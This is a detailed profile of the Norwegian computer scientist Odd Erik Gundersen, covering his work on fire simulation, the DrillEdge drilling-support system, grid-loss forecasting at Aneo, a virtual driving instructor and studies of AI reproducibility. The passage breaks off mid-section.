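# Odd Erik Gundersen: Career and Main Works

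## Who is Odd Erik Gundersen, and what posts has he held?

Odd Erik Gundersen is a Norwegian computer scientist. He is chief AI officer at Aneo, a renewable energy company in Trondheim, and an associate professor in the Department of Computer Science at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), in the same city. His most cited paper is about reproducibility, meaning whether other researchers who follow the documentation of a published AI experiment reach the same conclusions. Before his energy job, he worked on software for oil-well drilling, emergency calls and indoor maps, and before that on computer animations of fire.

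The fullest account of Gundersen's career is his *Curriculum Vitae*, dated 6 June 2025. He wrote it himself, so the job titles and the descriptions of his part in joint work are in his own words. Other records agree with most of its dates, and any differences are small.

### From simulated fire to a doctorate

Gundersen took a master's degree in computer science at NTNU in 2004. He was a research assistant there from 2005 to 2007, then held an administrative post and a university lectureship, and taught courses on image techniques and visualization. His first two conference papers, in 2004 and 2005, were about AI, specifically splitting a task into parts and allocating them, and groups of software agents that solve problems together.

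Gundersen then worked on computer graphics for several years, mostly on fire. In 2006 he and two master's students, Knut Erik Samuel Rødal and Geir Storli, published a method for simulating and drawing fire in real time on a graphics processor. The simulation was "physically based", meaning that the program computes the movement of the flames from physical equations, where a simpler program would replay a drawn animation. A paper with another student, Lars Tangvald, dealt with level of detail, a standard technique for reducing computation on what the viewer will hardly notice. It won a prize for best technical student paper. (Gundersen dates the prize to 2008 and the paper to 2007.) His work on explosions followed in 2007 and a framework for animating forest fires in 2009, by which time he had left the university for a company. In January 2011 he gave a guest lecture on animated fire at Texas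 A&M University.

The company was Verdande Technology, which made DrillEdge, a program that warned oil-well drillers of trouble by comparing live data with past cases. Gundersen worked there from 2007 to 2014 and lists six job titles, from software developer to chief technology officer. Verdande also took part in an EU-funded project on the treatment of pain, depression and fatigue, with Gundersen as scientific team leader. He co-authored the resulting studies of patients with advanced cancer, one of which tested a computerized body map for patients to mark their pain. The project began in 2006, which may be why the biographical note to Venable and Gundersen's *Letter from the Editors* (2021) dates his work applying AI in industry from that year, one year before his first company post.

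During the Verdande years Gundersen was also a guest researcher at NTNU, an affiliation with no working hours. On 3 December 2014 he defended a thesis there on case-based reasoning, the method behind DrillEdge, and received the degree of *doctor philosophiae*, or dr.philos. Unlike a PhD candidate in Norway, who enrols in a programme, takes courses and has an appointed supervisor, a dr.philos. candidate does the research independently and submits a finished thesis for the university to examine. Both degrees are full research doctorates, and the dr.philos. suits people who do their research in a job, as Gundersen did. His degree is easy to mistake for a PhD because NTNU issued the thesis in its series of PhD theses and the bibliographic page *Odd Erik Gundersen* also lists it as a PhD thesis.

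### Start-ups, then energy

After the defence, Gundersen moved from technology to operations. In 2015 he was chief operating officer of Råd, a company developing a decision-support tool to improve cooperation between the public and emergency call centres. The project had a budget of 8.6 million kroner, and its partners were the city of Trondheim, the city's university hospital and the regional fire and rescue service. Gundersen later published conference papers on the reaction time of emergency services and on calling out rescue helicopters.

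He held the same position from 2015 to 2018 at MazeMap, which makes digital maps of the insides of buildings. Much of the work he records from those years is project leadership. The largest project he led there, at 18.3 million kroner, aimed to make buildings accessible to everyone, and the Norwegian Association of the Blind and Partially Sighted was one of the partners. He also led one work package in a bigger project, at 43.9 million kroner. Its aim was to locate people indoors in three dimensions without installing dedicated equipment in the building. He also supervised a postdoctoral researcher at NTNU who worked on generating indoor maps automatically, an early example of his two careers benefiting each other.

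Gundersen started his energy job in 2017, before his MazeMap job had ended. He lists it as "Chief AI Officer, Aneo AS" from that year, but his employer then was TrønderEnergi, a utility, and he counts his time there and at Aneo as a single appointment. Aneo says it began as a collaboration between TrønderEnergi and the investment fund HitecVision. It now has just over 300 employees and operates more than 200 wind turbines. The Aneo name came into use between 2021, when the note to the letter by Venable and Gundersen still gave his employer as "TrønderEnergi", and November 2022, when he gave a keynote entitled "Predictive maintenance at Aneo".

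He has also worked, on a smaller scale, in driver training. From 2018 to 2023 he was scientific adviser to Way, which teaches people to drive in simulators, and in 2023 he co-founded Virtur. According to *VIRTUR AS*, an entry in a company database last updated in September 2025, Virtur dates from 25 May 2023 and develops driving simulator software to sell or rent out. It had six employees, and in 2024 it took in 240,000 kroner and lost 11.3 million, so it still depended on its investors' money.

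### Does he still hold both posts?

Gundersen says he has been an adjunct associate professor at NTNU since 2015, working 20% of full time, or about one day a week. In August 2026, the computer science department's staff list, *People*, included him in the Data and Artificial Intelligence group as "Associate Professor", without "adjunct".

NTNU's staff list gives Gundersen's title as "Associate Professor" but marks some other people as "Adjunct", which is some evidence that his 20% post became a full one after June 2025. If it did, his job at Aneo would also be in doubt, since few people hold two full-time posts. But NTNU's *Webinar series* page also calls him "Associate Professor", next to "Chief AI Officer at Aneo AS". The page is undated, but the talk it announces deals with ChatGPT and Gemini, so it is from 2023 or later. NTNU has therefore left out "adjunct" while he was working at Aneo,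 and the staff list probably does the same, though his post may have changed since mid-2025.

Gundersen's CV, the latest dated evidence for his job at Aneo, lists the job with no end date. He therefore still held it in June 2025 and probably kept it after that, though this is unconfirmed.

### Teaching and supervision

By June 2025 Gundersen had supervised 74 master's students, a large number for a post of one day a week. He lists 57 of them under 2017 or later. Their thesis subjects closely follow his jobs. In 2006 his students were simulating cloth, water and fire. Of the six theses he lists for 2025, four are about wind power, on subjects such as forecasting a wind farm's output and trading that power on the short-term market. Students also did much of the work behind his papers, from the fire simulations to the reproducibility studies.

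By the same date, he had been main supervisor to seven doctoral students and co-supervisor to four more. One of the seven has worked on an automated driving tutor, one on the sources of irreproducibility in machine learning, and one on how Scandinavian rivers change over time. The other four have worked on energy or the control of physical systems. In August 2026, NTNU still listed four of the seven as doctoral students: Kevin Coakley, Gunnar Grotmol, Aleksandra Jekic and Håkon Hanisch Kjærnli.

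Gundersen's company and university posts overlap in two of the energy doctorates. These are industrial PhDs, in which the student does the research at a company while a university supervises it and awards the degree. The company is Aneo, and Gundersen leads both projects, which have Research Council of Norway numbers and budgets of 3.7 and 6.5 million kroner. He is responsible for the research both as Aneo's head of AI and as the student's academic supervisor. The arrangement gives students real data and problems to work on, but it also gives the company's needs a good deal of influence over what they study.

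He has done less classroom teaching, and it has moved from graphics to AI. He ran the course on graphics and visualization in 2015, the introductory AI course in 2016 and 2022, and a course on AI methods in 2016 and 2018. In 2023 and 2024 he coordinated the department's seminar for doctoral students.

### The Norwegian AI Society

Gundersen has chaired the Norwegian AI Society, a small organisation, since 2018, after ten years as vice chair. EurAI, the European association to which the society belongs, describes it in *Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Society (NAIS)* as a non-profit body, founded in 1985, that represents the country's AI community and promotes the study and use of AI. An older EurAI page, *NAIS*, describes it as a working group within the Norwegian Computer Society and lists a board of eleven, headed by Gundersen, with members from universities, research institutes and a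 consultancy.

The society's main event is a symposium. UiT's *2025 Norwegian AI Society Symposium* (2025), the announcement by the university in Tromsø that hosted that year's meeting, describes it as a place for researchers and practitioners from Norway and Scandinavia to show work in progress and meet businesses. Jenssen and Bach (2025), in *Proceedings of the 6th Symposium of the Norwegian AI Society (NAIS 2025)*, count 23 submissions, of which nine went into the published volume. Gundersen sat on the programme committee, which reviews the papers, and had co-chaired the symposium in 2008 and 2009. Since 2024 the society has also given an annual award for the best doctoral thesis in AI, and the board, which Gundersen leads, picks the winner. In the 2025 round it chose from five theses and gave the award to Mina Young Pedersen for work on the logic of social networks.

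His current position as chair is less certain than his NTNU post. The older board list is undated and gives his employer as TrønderEnergi, so it probably dates from 2022 or earlier. The only remaining source is the CV, which lists him as chair in June 2025.

### *AI Magazine*

His other post is international, with *AI Magazine*, the quarterly of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI is a scientific society founded in 1979 that runs one of the field's leading conferences. Most AI journals publish new results for specialists, while the magazine's stated aim is to explain the state of the art clearly enough for people who work in other parts of the field. It also publishes conference reports and news of the association.

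Gundersen began writing a column on reproducibility for the magazine in 2018 and became an associate editor in 2020. In 2021 he and K. Brent Venable, a computer scientist in Florida who works on how machines can reason about preferences, succeeded Ashok Goel as co-editors-in-chief. The two decide what sort of magazine it should be, while associate editors do most of the daily handling of manuscripts, dividing the general articles, columns and special issues among themselves.

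When they started, Venable and Gundersen argued that the field had outgrown the magazine. Submissions to the AAAI conference had risen from 400 in 2001 to nearly 10,000 in 2021, and more than thirty countries had written national AI strategies within a couple of years. They wanted authors and editors from more countries, and more contributions from women and minorities. They planned to keep publishing senior researchers' arguments about controversial questions, after a review for scientific soundness. They announced that the magazine would be digital only from spring 2022, with an expanded interactive edition that would include videos and question-and-answer sessions to attract younger readers.

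Since 2021, Gundersen has also sat on AAAI's publications and finance committees and attended its executive council as an observer.

He still appears to hold the editorship. AAAI's *Editorial Team* listed him and Venable as coeditors in May 2026, but this is weak evidence because the page may not have changed since 2021. Its associate editors are the same five people the pair thanked in their letter that year. Interactive AI Magazine's *About Us* is better evidence. In August 2026 it also listed Gundersen and Venable as co-editors-in-chief, but one of the five associate editors from 2021 had gone and three new ones had joined, so someone had revised the list after the pair took over and kept them at the top.

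## What did he build for oil drilling, and how did it lead to a doctorate?

Verdande Technology built DrillEdge to help engineers monitor oil wells, a job that people do badly. By 2012 more and more oil companies were monitoring their wells from remote centres, where experienced engineers followed the measurements from several rigs and advised the less experienced crews on site. *A Real-Time Decision Support System for High Cost Oil-Well Drilling Operations* (Gundersen, Sørmo and colleagues, 2012) describes engineers who stare at graphs for 12 hours at a time. Even a good engineer could hardly follow more than a few wells at once, and the next shift might not hear about a symptom that had seemed unimportant to the last. Old incident reports might have helped, but engineers rarely looked them up, because a search usually returned too many documents or too few.

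Mistakes were expensive. A single 6,000-metre well in the North Sea could cost $100 million to drill, and delays took up as much as 30% of the time on complex wells.

### How a past case helps with a new well

Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by finding similar old ones and reusing what people learned from them. In 1994, Enric Plaza and Agnar Aamodt, an NTNU computer scientist and one of Gundersen's co-authors, described the method as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain.

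One of the problems DrillEdge covered was stuck pipe, which happens when the drill string, the long column of pipe that turns the bit, jams in the hole. The crew may then have to drill part of the well again. There are often signs beforehand. The crew needs unusual force to pull the string up ("overpull"), the torque becomes erratic, or debris plugs the space around the pipe ("pack-off").

A case in DrillEdge records one such episode from a real well in two parts. The first part is for the computer and contains the symptoms, the rock type, the drilling fluid, the shape of the well and the equipment at the bottom of the string. It lists the symptoms both by depth and by time, because some trouble returns whenever the bit passes the same spot and some builds up over a couple of hours. The second part is a text for people, in which a drilling expert explains what the crew was doing, what symptoms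 they saw, how they responded and what they should have done.

The program retrieves cases by comparing the current well with the stored cases at every time step. It scores the similarity of each feature, combines the scores within each section, and then combines the section scores into one figure. Any case that is at least 50% similar appears on a round display called the radar, with better matches nearer the centre. The engineer clicks on a case to read its advice, which is the reuse step. The engineer also does the revision, judging whether advice from another well fits this one. If no stored case covers the situation, the engineer writes a new one, usually for other experts to review, and the program retains it.

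### From sensor readings to symptoms

Verdande had first tried to predict problems directly from the sensor readings with machine learning, but there were few examples to learn from because a serious incident such as stuck pipe happens only a few times a year. A rig may have only 10 to 20 measurements worth monitoring, but the warning signs lie in how these measurements change over 12 to 24 hours. Simple alarms missed most of these patterns, and full physical models required knowledge of the rock that drillers often lack.

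The developers therefore split the task in two. Small programs called software agents turn the raw readings into named symptoms, each detecting one kind. The case-based part then compares symptoms and their context, and at that level even a single past case can be useful. Each agent took several rounds to get right, because a drilling expert can easily point to a symptom on a graph but is not conscious of all the rules of thumb behind that judgement. The developers tested each version on as much data as possible, reviewed the results with the expert and revised the agent.

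Some agents use very simple physics. One calculates

FH = ROP / (WOB^1.5 × RPM)

where ROP is the speed at which the bit advances, WOB is the weight on it and RPM is its rotations per minute. If the crew doubles the weight and keeps the rotation constant, the bit should advance about 2.8 times as fast in the same rock. If it advances only twice as fast, FH falls by about 30%, which suggests harder rock. (Gundersen and colleagues call FH "formation hardness", but by their formula a high value means soft rock.) The overpull agent is simpler still. It establishes the normal load on the hook that holds the string and flags readings too far above it.

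Verdande chose case-based reasoning over other learning methods that could have handled the second stage, mainly because its users were experts who would want reasons for a warning, and a past case provides them. DrillEdge shows the engineer similar cases and leaves the conclusion to them, without stating a prediction. The developers found that this helped them present it as "a tool rather than a threat to the expertise of the user".

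### Did it work?

The first customer version of DrillEdge came out in 2009, after about 20 person-years of work and $4.5 million in spending. About $3 million of that came from a project funded by the Research Council of Norway and the oil company Statoil. By 2012 customers had used DrillEdge on more than 200 wells, and it was monitoring about 30 drilling operations at a time. More than 20 of these were on rigs in Oman for the national oil company, so most of the live use depended on one customer. Shell used DrillEdge in its American centres, and the service company Baker Hughes had agreed to include it in the monitoring services it sold.

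Gundersen and colleagues also report two tests on old data, in which Verdande did not know when or where the trouble had occurred. In the first, on several wells in Latin America, DrillEdge "consistently" predicted stuck pipe six to eight hours ahead. The second test was for lost circulation, in which drilling fluid escapes into the rock. DrillEdge detected the first signs three days before the well suffered total losses.

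That is plenty of time to act, but the figures come from the seller and don't include the number of incidents in the first test, the false-alarm rate, or a comparison with engineers reading the same data. The missing false-alarm rate matters most, because a program that gives enough warnings will give one before every incident.

The trade press adds a little evidence. World Oil (2011) printed a plot from a well where DrillEdge had flagged high torque before the drill string broke. According to E&P Magazine, the oil company Swift ran the program without Verdande's staff watching after a successful first trial. This is somewhat better evidence, because it depended on the customer finding the warnings useful.

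According to the 2012 paper, reducing lost time by 5% across the world's offshore rigs would save more than $2.1 billion a year. By the paper's own figures (1,190 rigs, about 70% of them working, at $144,000 a day), the rigs cost about $44 billion a year to rent, so $2.1 billion is the cost of about 5% of all rig time, not 5% of lost time. To save 5% of the total time on a well that loses 30%, DrillEdge would have to prevent a sixth of the delays, far more than 5% of them.

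The paper won a Deployed Application Award at the 2012 conference on Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence (IAAI), which AAAI runs for AI systems in practical use. Gundersen and his co-authors, Frode Sørmo, Aamodt and Pål Skalle, published a longer version in *AI Magazine* in 2013, as *A Real‐Time Decision Support System for High Cost Oil Well Drilling Operations*.

Case-based reasoning for drilling predated Gundersen's job, as Aamodt and the NTNU petroleum engineer Skalle had published on it in 2000. Gundersen names his three co-authors as the company's founders. He says he led the writing of the paper and wrote the largest share of it. He claims only "my share" of the system's development, administration and research, and credits many contributors over several years.

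### A faster comparison that Verdande could not use

Gundersen did one part of the research alone. DrillEdge had trouble retrieving cases when the lists of symptoms grew long, and in 2012 he published a faster way to compare the lists.

Edit distance, a standard measure of how much two sequences differ, illustrates the difficulty. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. For example, if the current well has shown overpull, overpull and pack-off, a past case might have overpull, took weight (resistance while lowering the string), overpull and pack-off. Inserting "took weight" into the current list makes the two identical, so the distance is 1. Dividing by the length of the longer list gives a similarity of 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. The usual method compares every symptom in one list with every symptom in the other, which takes 3 ×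 4 = 12 comparisons. Lists a hundred times as long would need 120,000, and the program has to repeat the work for each stored case as new data arrive.

Gundersen's alternative was to turn each sequence into a vector, a fixed set of numbers, on the assumption that events close to a point of interest, such as the present moment, matter most. A toy version, much simpler than his, gives the latest symptom a weight of 1, the one before it 1/2, then 1/4 and 1/8, and adds up the weights for each kind of symptom:

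| | Overpull | Took weight | Pack-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current well | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Past case | 0.625 | 0.25 | 1 |

A common way to compare vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0.97 here. Once the program has the vectors, comparing them takes only a few multiplications however long the lists were, because there are still only three kinds of symptom. But the vectors lose some detail. The extra symptom lowers the similarity by only 3%, compared with a quarter under edit distance.

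Gundersen tested his own method in four experiments, on synthetic and real-time data. He says it solved the speed problem but had side effects that made it unusable in DrillEdge, and he calls the paper a rare example of a published negative result. Researchers who apply case-based reasoning to processes have since made some use of the metrics.

### The thesis

Gundersen brought this work together in his doctoral thesis, *Enhancing the Situation Awareness of Decision Makers by Applying Case-Based Reasoning* (2014). He asked whether case-based reasoning on live data could improve people's decisions by giving them better situation awareness.

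Situation awareness means knowing what is going on around you well enough to act. In 1995, the researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. An engineer might notice that the load on the hook is rising, understand that the hole is closing around the pipe, and foresee that the pipe will soon get stuck. DrillEdge offers some help at each level. Its agents detect the symptoms, similar cases suggest what the symptoms mean, and the outcomes of those cases indicate what may happen next in the well.

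Gundersen's argument starts from the observation that people who monitor graphs get bored, tired and distracted, but he says explicitly that the thesis is about informing decisions, not automating them. A later patent of his, *Monitoring a situation by comparing parallel data streams*, explains that it is "neither feasible nor desirable" to remove the human when an oil-well operator or a surgeon faces a critical or complicated decision.

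This makes the program's errors less dangerous, because an engineer can ignore a case that does not fit. It also means the program helps only if somebody notices the radar, and a bored engineer can miss that too. Verdande later added email alerts. The two blind tests of DrillEdge measured how early its warnings appeared, which is only indirect evidence that engineers would understand more or decide better.

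The thesis lists four contributions. Two are close to the product: a way to represent drilling situations as cases, and an architecture that combines symptom recognition with case-based reasoning on live data. Another is a similarity metric for sequences of complex events. This is apparently the metric from 2012, in which case a method Verdande could not use still counted towards the degree. The last and most general is a "knowledge level" model of situations and how people assess them, which describes what someone has to know and work out, whatever software they use.

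### Patents and bankruptcy

Gundersen is a co-inventor on five patents from his time at Verdande. The first three, granted in 2012 and 2013, cover the drilling system and also name Aamodt, Skalle and Sørmo. One of them, *Method and system for monitoring a drilling operation*, describes an earlier European system in which the engineer had to type a description of the situation into a database query. The patented system replaces the typing with automatic, continuous matching and shows the results on the radar.

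The other two patents, from 2017, are not specific to drilling. *Monitoring a situation by generating an overall similarity score* gives financial data as an example of streams too large for existing case-based systems. Verdande had been trying to enter new markets for some years. Cleantech Group's *Verdande Technology* records a 45 million kroner (about $8 million) investment in October 2012 to take the method beyond energy. In Oil IT Journal's *Verdande CBR*, Sørmo saw a use for it in finance, and the company also proposed giving surgical teams feedback during operations.

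Verdande was still gaining customers in the oil industry in August 2014, when the American producer Hess chose DrillEdge. But Verdande's board filed for bankruptcy before the end of the year, according to *Delårsrapport, 4. kvartal 2014*, a quarterly report from the Norwegian state's investment company, Investinor. Investinor had invested in Verdande in 2012. It links one bankruptcy among its companies in the fourth quarter, evidently Verdande's, to the fall in the oil price. The price had started falling only that summer, so Verdande probably had little money in reserve. Gundersen defended his thesis in the same quarter as the bankruptcy.

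It is unclear what happened to DrillEdge afterwards. A related patent application by Bach, Gundersen and colleagues (2015), *Case-Based Reasoning*, still listed Verdande as the applicant when the patent office published it in April 2015. The last two patents were granted two years later, so someone must have kept those applications going. Gundersen writes about the program in the past tense and describes it as a commercial success "for some time". In November 2016 he gave a talk titled "Verdande Technology" in Trondheim at FuckUp Nights, a series of events where people talk about their professional failures.

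## What has he done with AI at Aneo and in driver training?

Gundersen leads the AI department at Aneo, formerly TrønderEnergi. Aneo owns and operates nine wind farms in Central Norway, two in Sweden and one in Finland. It calls itself Norway's second-largest developer of wind energy and says that, unlike most competitors, it keeps ownership of the plants it builds for as long as they operate. Its income therefore depends on how well it sells electricity, and it has to commit to selling much of it before it knows how hard the wind will blow.

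### Wind, trading and maintenance

Nordic producers and buyers bid for each hour of the next day in an auction that closes at noon. If a wind farm's owner sells 100 megawatt-hours for a certain hour and the turbines produce only 80, the national grid operator obtains the missing 20 elsewhere and charges the owner. *Day-ahead forecasting of losses in the distribution network* (2021), which Gundersen wrote with Dalal, Mølnå and others, explains that the pricing rules always leave whoever caused the imbalance worse off than if they had traded at the auction price. The charge was often close to that price, which averaged 20 to 30 euros per megawatt-hour, but it could reach 5,000, so a better forecast usually saves a little money and occasionally saves a lot.

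Most of the evidence about the department's work on wind comes from the company and a supplier. In NTNU's *Wind power* (2021), Gøril Forbord, TrønderEnergi's executive vice president for technology, said that AI automatically handled all the electricity from the company's wind farms, and that an AI "algotrader" did part of the trading in real time. *Flexible and Volatile Production*, a press release from Volue, which supplied the trading program, says more modestly that the program made "many decisions" that operators used to make. It adds that TrønderEnergi's AI department had contributed to the strategy behind the program. TrønderEnergi used it only for wind power at the time, and expected to double its production without hiring more staff. Neither Forbord nor Volue gives a forecast error or a trading profit, so it is hard to tell how well the systems worked.

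Forbord mostly described goals for maintenance. The company wanted to replace parts when they wore out, so that turbines would not stand idle for unnecessary repairs, and hoped that the equipment would eventually report its own faults and how long repairs would take. Gundersen administered a 9.7-million-kroner project on predicting turbine maintenance from 2019 to 2022, and a 27.2-million-kroner project on production planning and bidding. He has given several talks on predicting turbine maintenance, but none of the papers he lists has turbine maintenance in its title.

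### Forecasting lost electricity

The department's best-documented system forecasts grid loss, the electricity lost between the power plants and the customers. A local grid company has to buy this electricity on the market, so it must state before noon how much it expects to lose in each hour of the next day. TrønderEnergi provided these forecasts to Tensio, a grid company in its region.

Engineers could calculate the loss quite accurately if they knew how the current would flow, but the grid operator reroutes it from day to day and consumption changes with the weather and the hour. Tensio's figure also has to include electricity used by customers who have no contract with a retailer, for instance because they are between contracts, and their number is hard to predict.

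TrønderEnergi's earlier method was a polynomial regression with a squared term:

L = L₀ + kC²

Here L is the loss, C is the expected consumption, L₀ is the loss in an idle grid and k is a constant. C is squared because the heat loss in a wire grows with the square of the current. Operators recalculated L₀ and k about twice a year and changed the forecasts by hand when they looked wrong.

The replacement, introduced in July 2019, uses CatBoost, an open-source program that builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Dalal and colleagues had only 19 months of data, too little to tune a model carefully, and CatBoost performed best without much tuning. In their trials, its average error was 0.95 megawatts (MW), compared with 3.07 MW for a neural network.

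The inputs are weather forecasts, the calendar, the loss at the same hour a week earlier, and a forecast of total grid load from a second CatBoost model. Adding the load forecast cut the error by 25% in one of Tensio's three sub-grids and by 22% in another. The system uses week-old losses because the first measurements are unreliable. They can change by up to 40% from one day to the next and take almost a week to settle.

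Measurements also go missing, so the team trained several models for each sub-grid on different selections of inputs. Each sub-grid has eight models, including a fallback that repeats last week's losses, for a total of 24. Each day the system discards the models that lack an input and picks the one that did best on the same day of the previous week. In August 2019 a large new consumer was connected to one sub-grid, and the system selected the fallback for the 10 to 12 days the trained models needed to adjust.

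### How much better were the forecasts?

A common measure of such forecasts is the mean absolute error:

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

Each e is the actual loss minus the forecast for one hour, and n is the number of hours. If three forecasts miss by +3, −2 and +1 MW, the MAE is (3 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 2 MW. Without the absolute values, the misses would partly cancel and the forecasts would look better than they were.

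The conference version of the paper, *Day-Ahead Forecasting of Losses in the Distribution Network* (2020), reports that the MAE fell from 3.68 to 2.17 MW between mid-July and mid-October 2019, a cut of 41%. The magazine version uses percentage error, which divides each miss by the actual loss, and by that measure the error fell by 40%, from 12.17% to 7.26%. (Gundersen's CV gives the 40% as a cut in MAE, which makes little difference.)

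The old formula was a weak baseline in those months. It did worse than repeating last week's losses, which would have given an error of 9.00%, though Dalal and colleagues say this had not always been so. The new system's error was only 19% lower than that of repeating last week's losses. They also give its error over the same period as 8.11% in another comparison, without explaining the difference. The first 11 months of use, which included a winter, give a fairer comparison. The system's error was then 8.7%, against 12.28% for repeating last week's losses, a reduction of 29%.

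The improvement cut imbalance costs for Tensio's grids by about $15,000 a year and saved about 100 hours of manual work. The return was modest, but the system was easy to extend, and from June 2020 it also served two grids belonging to another customer. The team published its data, so outsiders can try to make better forecasts.

Grotmol, Furdal and colleagues presented an improved version in *A Robust and Scalable Stacked Ensemble for Day-Ahead Forecasting of Distribution Network Losses* (2023). According to Gundersen, two interns in his department made the improvements. The new version combines the forecasts of all the models whose inputs are available, whereas the old one selected a single model. It also includes more types of model and predicts the logarithm of the loss, which rules out impossible negative forecasts. In just over three months of use in 2022, it reduced the MAE by 10.7%,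 from 5.05 to 4.51 MW. Its error relative to the size of the losses was about the same on three new grids.

The two tests are too different to combine their 40% and 11% cuts and conclude that 53% of the original error remained (0.60 × 0.89). The same system's error rose from 2.17 MW in 2019 to 5.05 MW in 2022, so the second test must have covered larger losses or harder conditions. One known change is that load measurements for the Tensio grids, an important input, became unavailable in June 2020. The company had retired the old formula by 2022, so nobody knows how large its error would have been that year.

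Both conference papers won a Deployed Application Award at IAAI, in 2020 and 2023, as the DrillEdge paper had in 2012.

### Research with NTNU

The main research project linking Aneo and NTNU is Robust Intelligent Control (RICO), which had a budget of 14 million kroner. Gundersen, who led the project, dates it to 2022–2025. NTNU's *Research areas* lists him with Helge Langseth, a computer scientist who has worked for both NTNU and Aneo. The other partners were the research institute SINTEF and the companies Ohmia Retail and Solution Seeker.

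Control here means software that operates equipment, for instance by deciding when to charge a car. According to the Research Council of Norway, which funded the project, AI controllers have outperformed traditional ones in several fields, but industry has made little use of them because they are not robust enough. A controller that does well in a simulation may fail when a measurement is wrong or something unusual happens, and in a power plant such a failure can injure people or damage equipment. The partners planned to develop more robust methods, and ways to measure their robustness, for hydropower, car charging, oil production and electricity use in smart buildings. The council's description does not include any results.

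Some related work has appeared. Kjærnli, Mas-Ribas and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Robustness of Time-series Forecasting Models with CounterfacTS*, written with Langseth and Gundersen, released a tool for finding out where a forecasting model breaks down. The tool splits a series of measurements, such as hourly electricity use, into parts that add up to the original:

x = T + S + R

T is the long-term trend, S is the regular cycle and R is whatever remains. The user changes one part and sees how the forecast responds. Doubling S, for example, simulates a customer whose use swings twice as far between day and night. The tool also shows how close the altered series is to the training data, because forecasts tend to fail on data unlike what the model trained on. Kjærnli and colleagues used altered series as extra training data and improved forecasts for conditions that the original data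 had not covered. The new consumer that disrupted the grid-loss models in 2019 created conditions of this kind, although the tool comes with public data sets, not Aneo's.

Aneo and NTNU are also partners in InterOpt, a hydropower project running from 2024 to 2028, according to SINTEF's *How AI could squeeze more value from Norwegian hydropower*. Producers have to decide each day which generators to run, and an exact calculation is slow. The researchers propose running a fast, approximate calculation and using machine learning to predict which generators would be on in the exact solution. SINTEF does not mention Gundersen, but the problem is similar to the topic of one of the industrial doctorates he leads, which is fast optimization across several power markets.

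### A driving instructor in a simulator

From 2018 to 2023 Gundersen also led a 24.4-million-kroner project with Way, a driving school that develops its own simulators. The project was meant to automate the feedback learner drivers get from a teacher.

The student sits in a real car on a moving platform, surrounded by a projected landscape. Every 20 milliseconds the program updates a knowledge graph, a network of objects and the relations between them, such as which lane a car is in and which junction the lane leads to. More than 70 software agents work on this graph. As in DrillEdge, simple agents pick out single facts, such as whether the indicator is on, and others combine these into an assessment. The developers wrote most of the rules by hand, with help from driving teachers. Machine learning would have required many drives marked by experts, and would have made it harder to explain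 to a student what was wrong.

For example, when the student enters a junction, the program checks whether the student gave way. It looks for cars that have priority on a crossing path and calculates when each, had it kept its speed, would have reached the points where the student's car was. The program requires a gap of three seconds, so a student who is at the crossing point at second 10 fails if the other car would have arrived at second 12. The student fails even if the other driver braked and there was no collision.

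In *A virtual driving instructor that assesses driving performance on par with human experts* (2024), Rehm, Reshodko and Gundersen compared the program with seven driving teachers, researchers and official examiners. They recorded 21 students in three simulated lessons: overtaking, city driving with complex junctions, and a copy of a Norwegian town with many roundabouts. The experts watched the recordings and passed or failed the students on points such as signalling and lane position. After a committee corrected apparent slips, the majority view became the standard for judging both the program and each expert.

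| Lesson | Mistakes caught: program | Mistakes caught: single experts | Correct actions passed: program | Correct actions passed: single experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 90% | 58–90% | 95% | 82–95% |
| Town | 85% | 35–78% | 96% | 91–98% |
| City | 86% | 46–57% | 95% | 94–98% |

On these figures, the program caught more mistakes than almost any single expert. But the developers had tuned it on the same drives and majority verdicts used to test it, an advantage the experts did not have. A stricter test would have used students the developers had never seen. The testers also had a stake in the result, since Rehm and Reshodko were affiliated with Way and Gundersen was its scientific adviser.

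The false alarms matter more than they appear to in the table, because students do most things correctly. In the city lesson, students made 153 mistakes and performed 1,034 actions correctly. The program caught about 132 of the mistakes but also failed about 52 (5%) of the correct actions, so more than a quarter of its criticisms were wrong by the experts' standard. Over half of these false alarms concerned smooth braking. On giving way, the program disagreed with the experts in only 6 of 474 cases.

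The comparison left out mirror and blind-spot checks because the simulator had no reliable eye-tracking. These checks accounted for a large share of students' mistakes. At roundabouts, students made an average of 3.3 observation mistakes and 0.9 mistakes of all other kinds combined.

Way had been using the program commercially since June 2021, in five simulators at three sites. *The Virtual Driving Instructor* (Rehm, Reshodko et al., 2024) reports that 623 students trained in the simulators in 2022. One teacher could supervise three students at a time, but five could be too many. Students surveyed about 316 sessions fully agreed with the program's feedback in 32% of them, partly agreed in 55% and disagreed in about 10%. In interviews, students objected mainly to its comments on indicators and mirrors. The paper won Gundersen and his co-authors another Deployed Application Award at IAAI in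 2024.

In an article from NTNU, Gundersen says that AI instructors are "on par with human driving instructors" at systematically evaluating learners, which is a narrower claim than saying they teach equally well. Rehm and colleagues acknowledge that the program's effect on students' driving on real roads still needs fuller evaluation.

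## What has he found about whether AI research can be reproduced?

Gundersen's work on reproducibility began in case-based reasoning. In 2013 he and David Aha, an AI researcher at the US Naval Research Laboratory, tried to confirm experimental results that authors at the field's international conference had volunteered for checking. They described the exercise in a workshop paper, *A Reproducibility Process for Case-Based Reasoning*. (Gundersen's CV lists it under the 22nd conference, but the workshop proceedings, ICCBR (2013), place it at the 21st.) Authors who doubt their own results are unlikely to volunteer, so such an exercise reveals little about AI research in general.

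### How well do authors document their experiments?

Five years later, Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018) examined a much broader sample in *State of the Art*. It covered 400 papers from two leading conferences, AAAI and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), with 100 from each of four meetings between 2013 and 2016. They chose all but 50 at random. Sigbjørn Kjensmo, a master's student, read 350 of the papers and Gundersen read the rest. They found that 325 of the 400 papers reported experiments.

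They gave each of these 325 a yes or no on 16 items, in three groups. Five items concern the method, such as whether the authors state the problem they are solving and give pseudocode, a step-by-step outline of the algorithm for human readers. Four concern the data, including the test set and the program's raw output. Seven concern the experiment, including the hypothesis, the code, the hardware and the settings. The broadest score is the average of the three groups:

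score = (method + data + experiment) / 3

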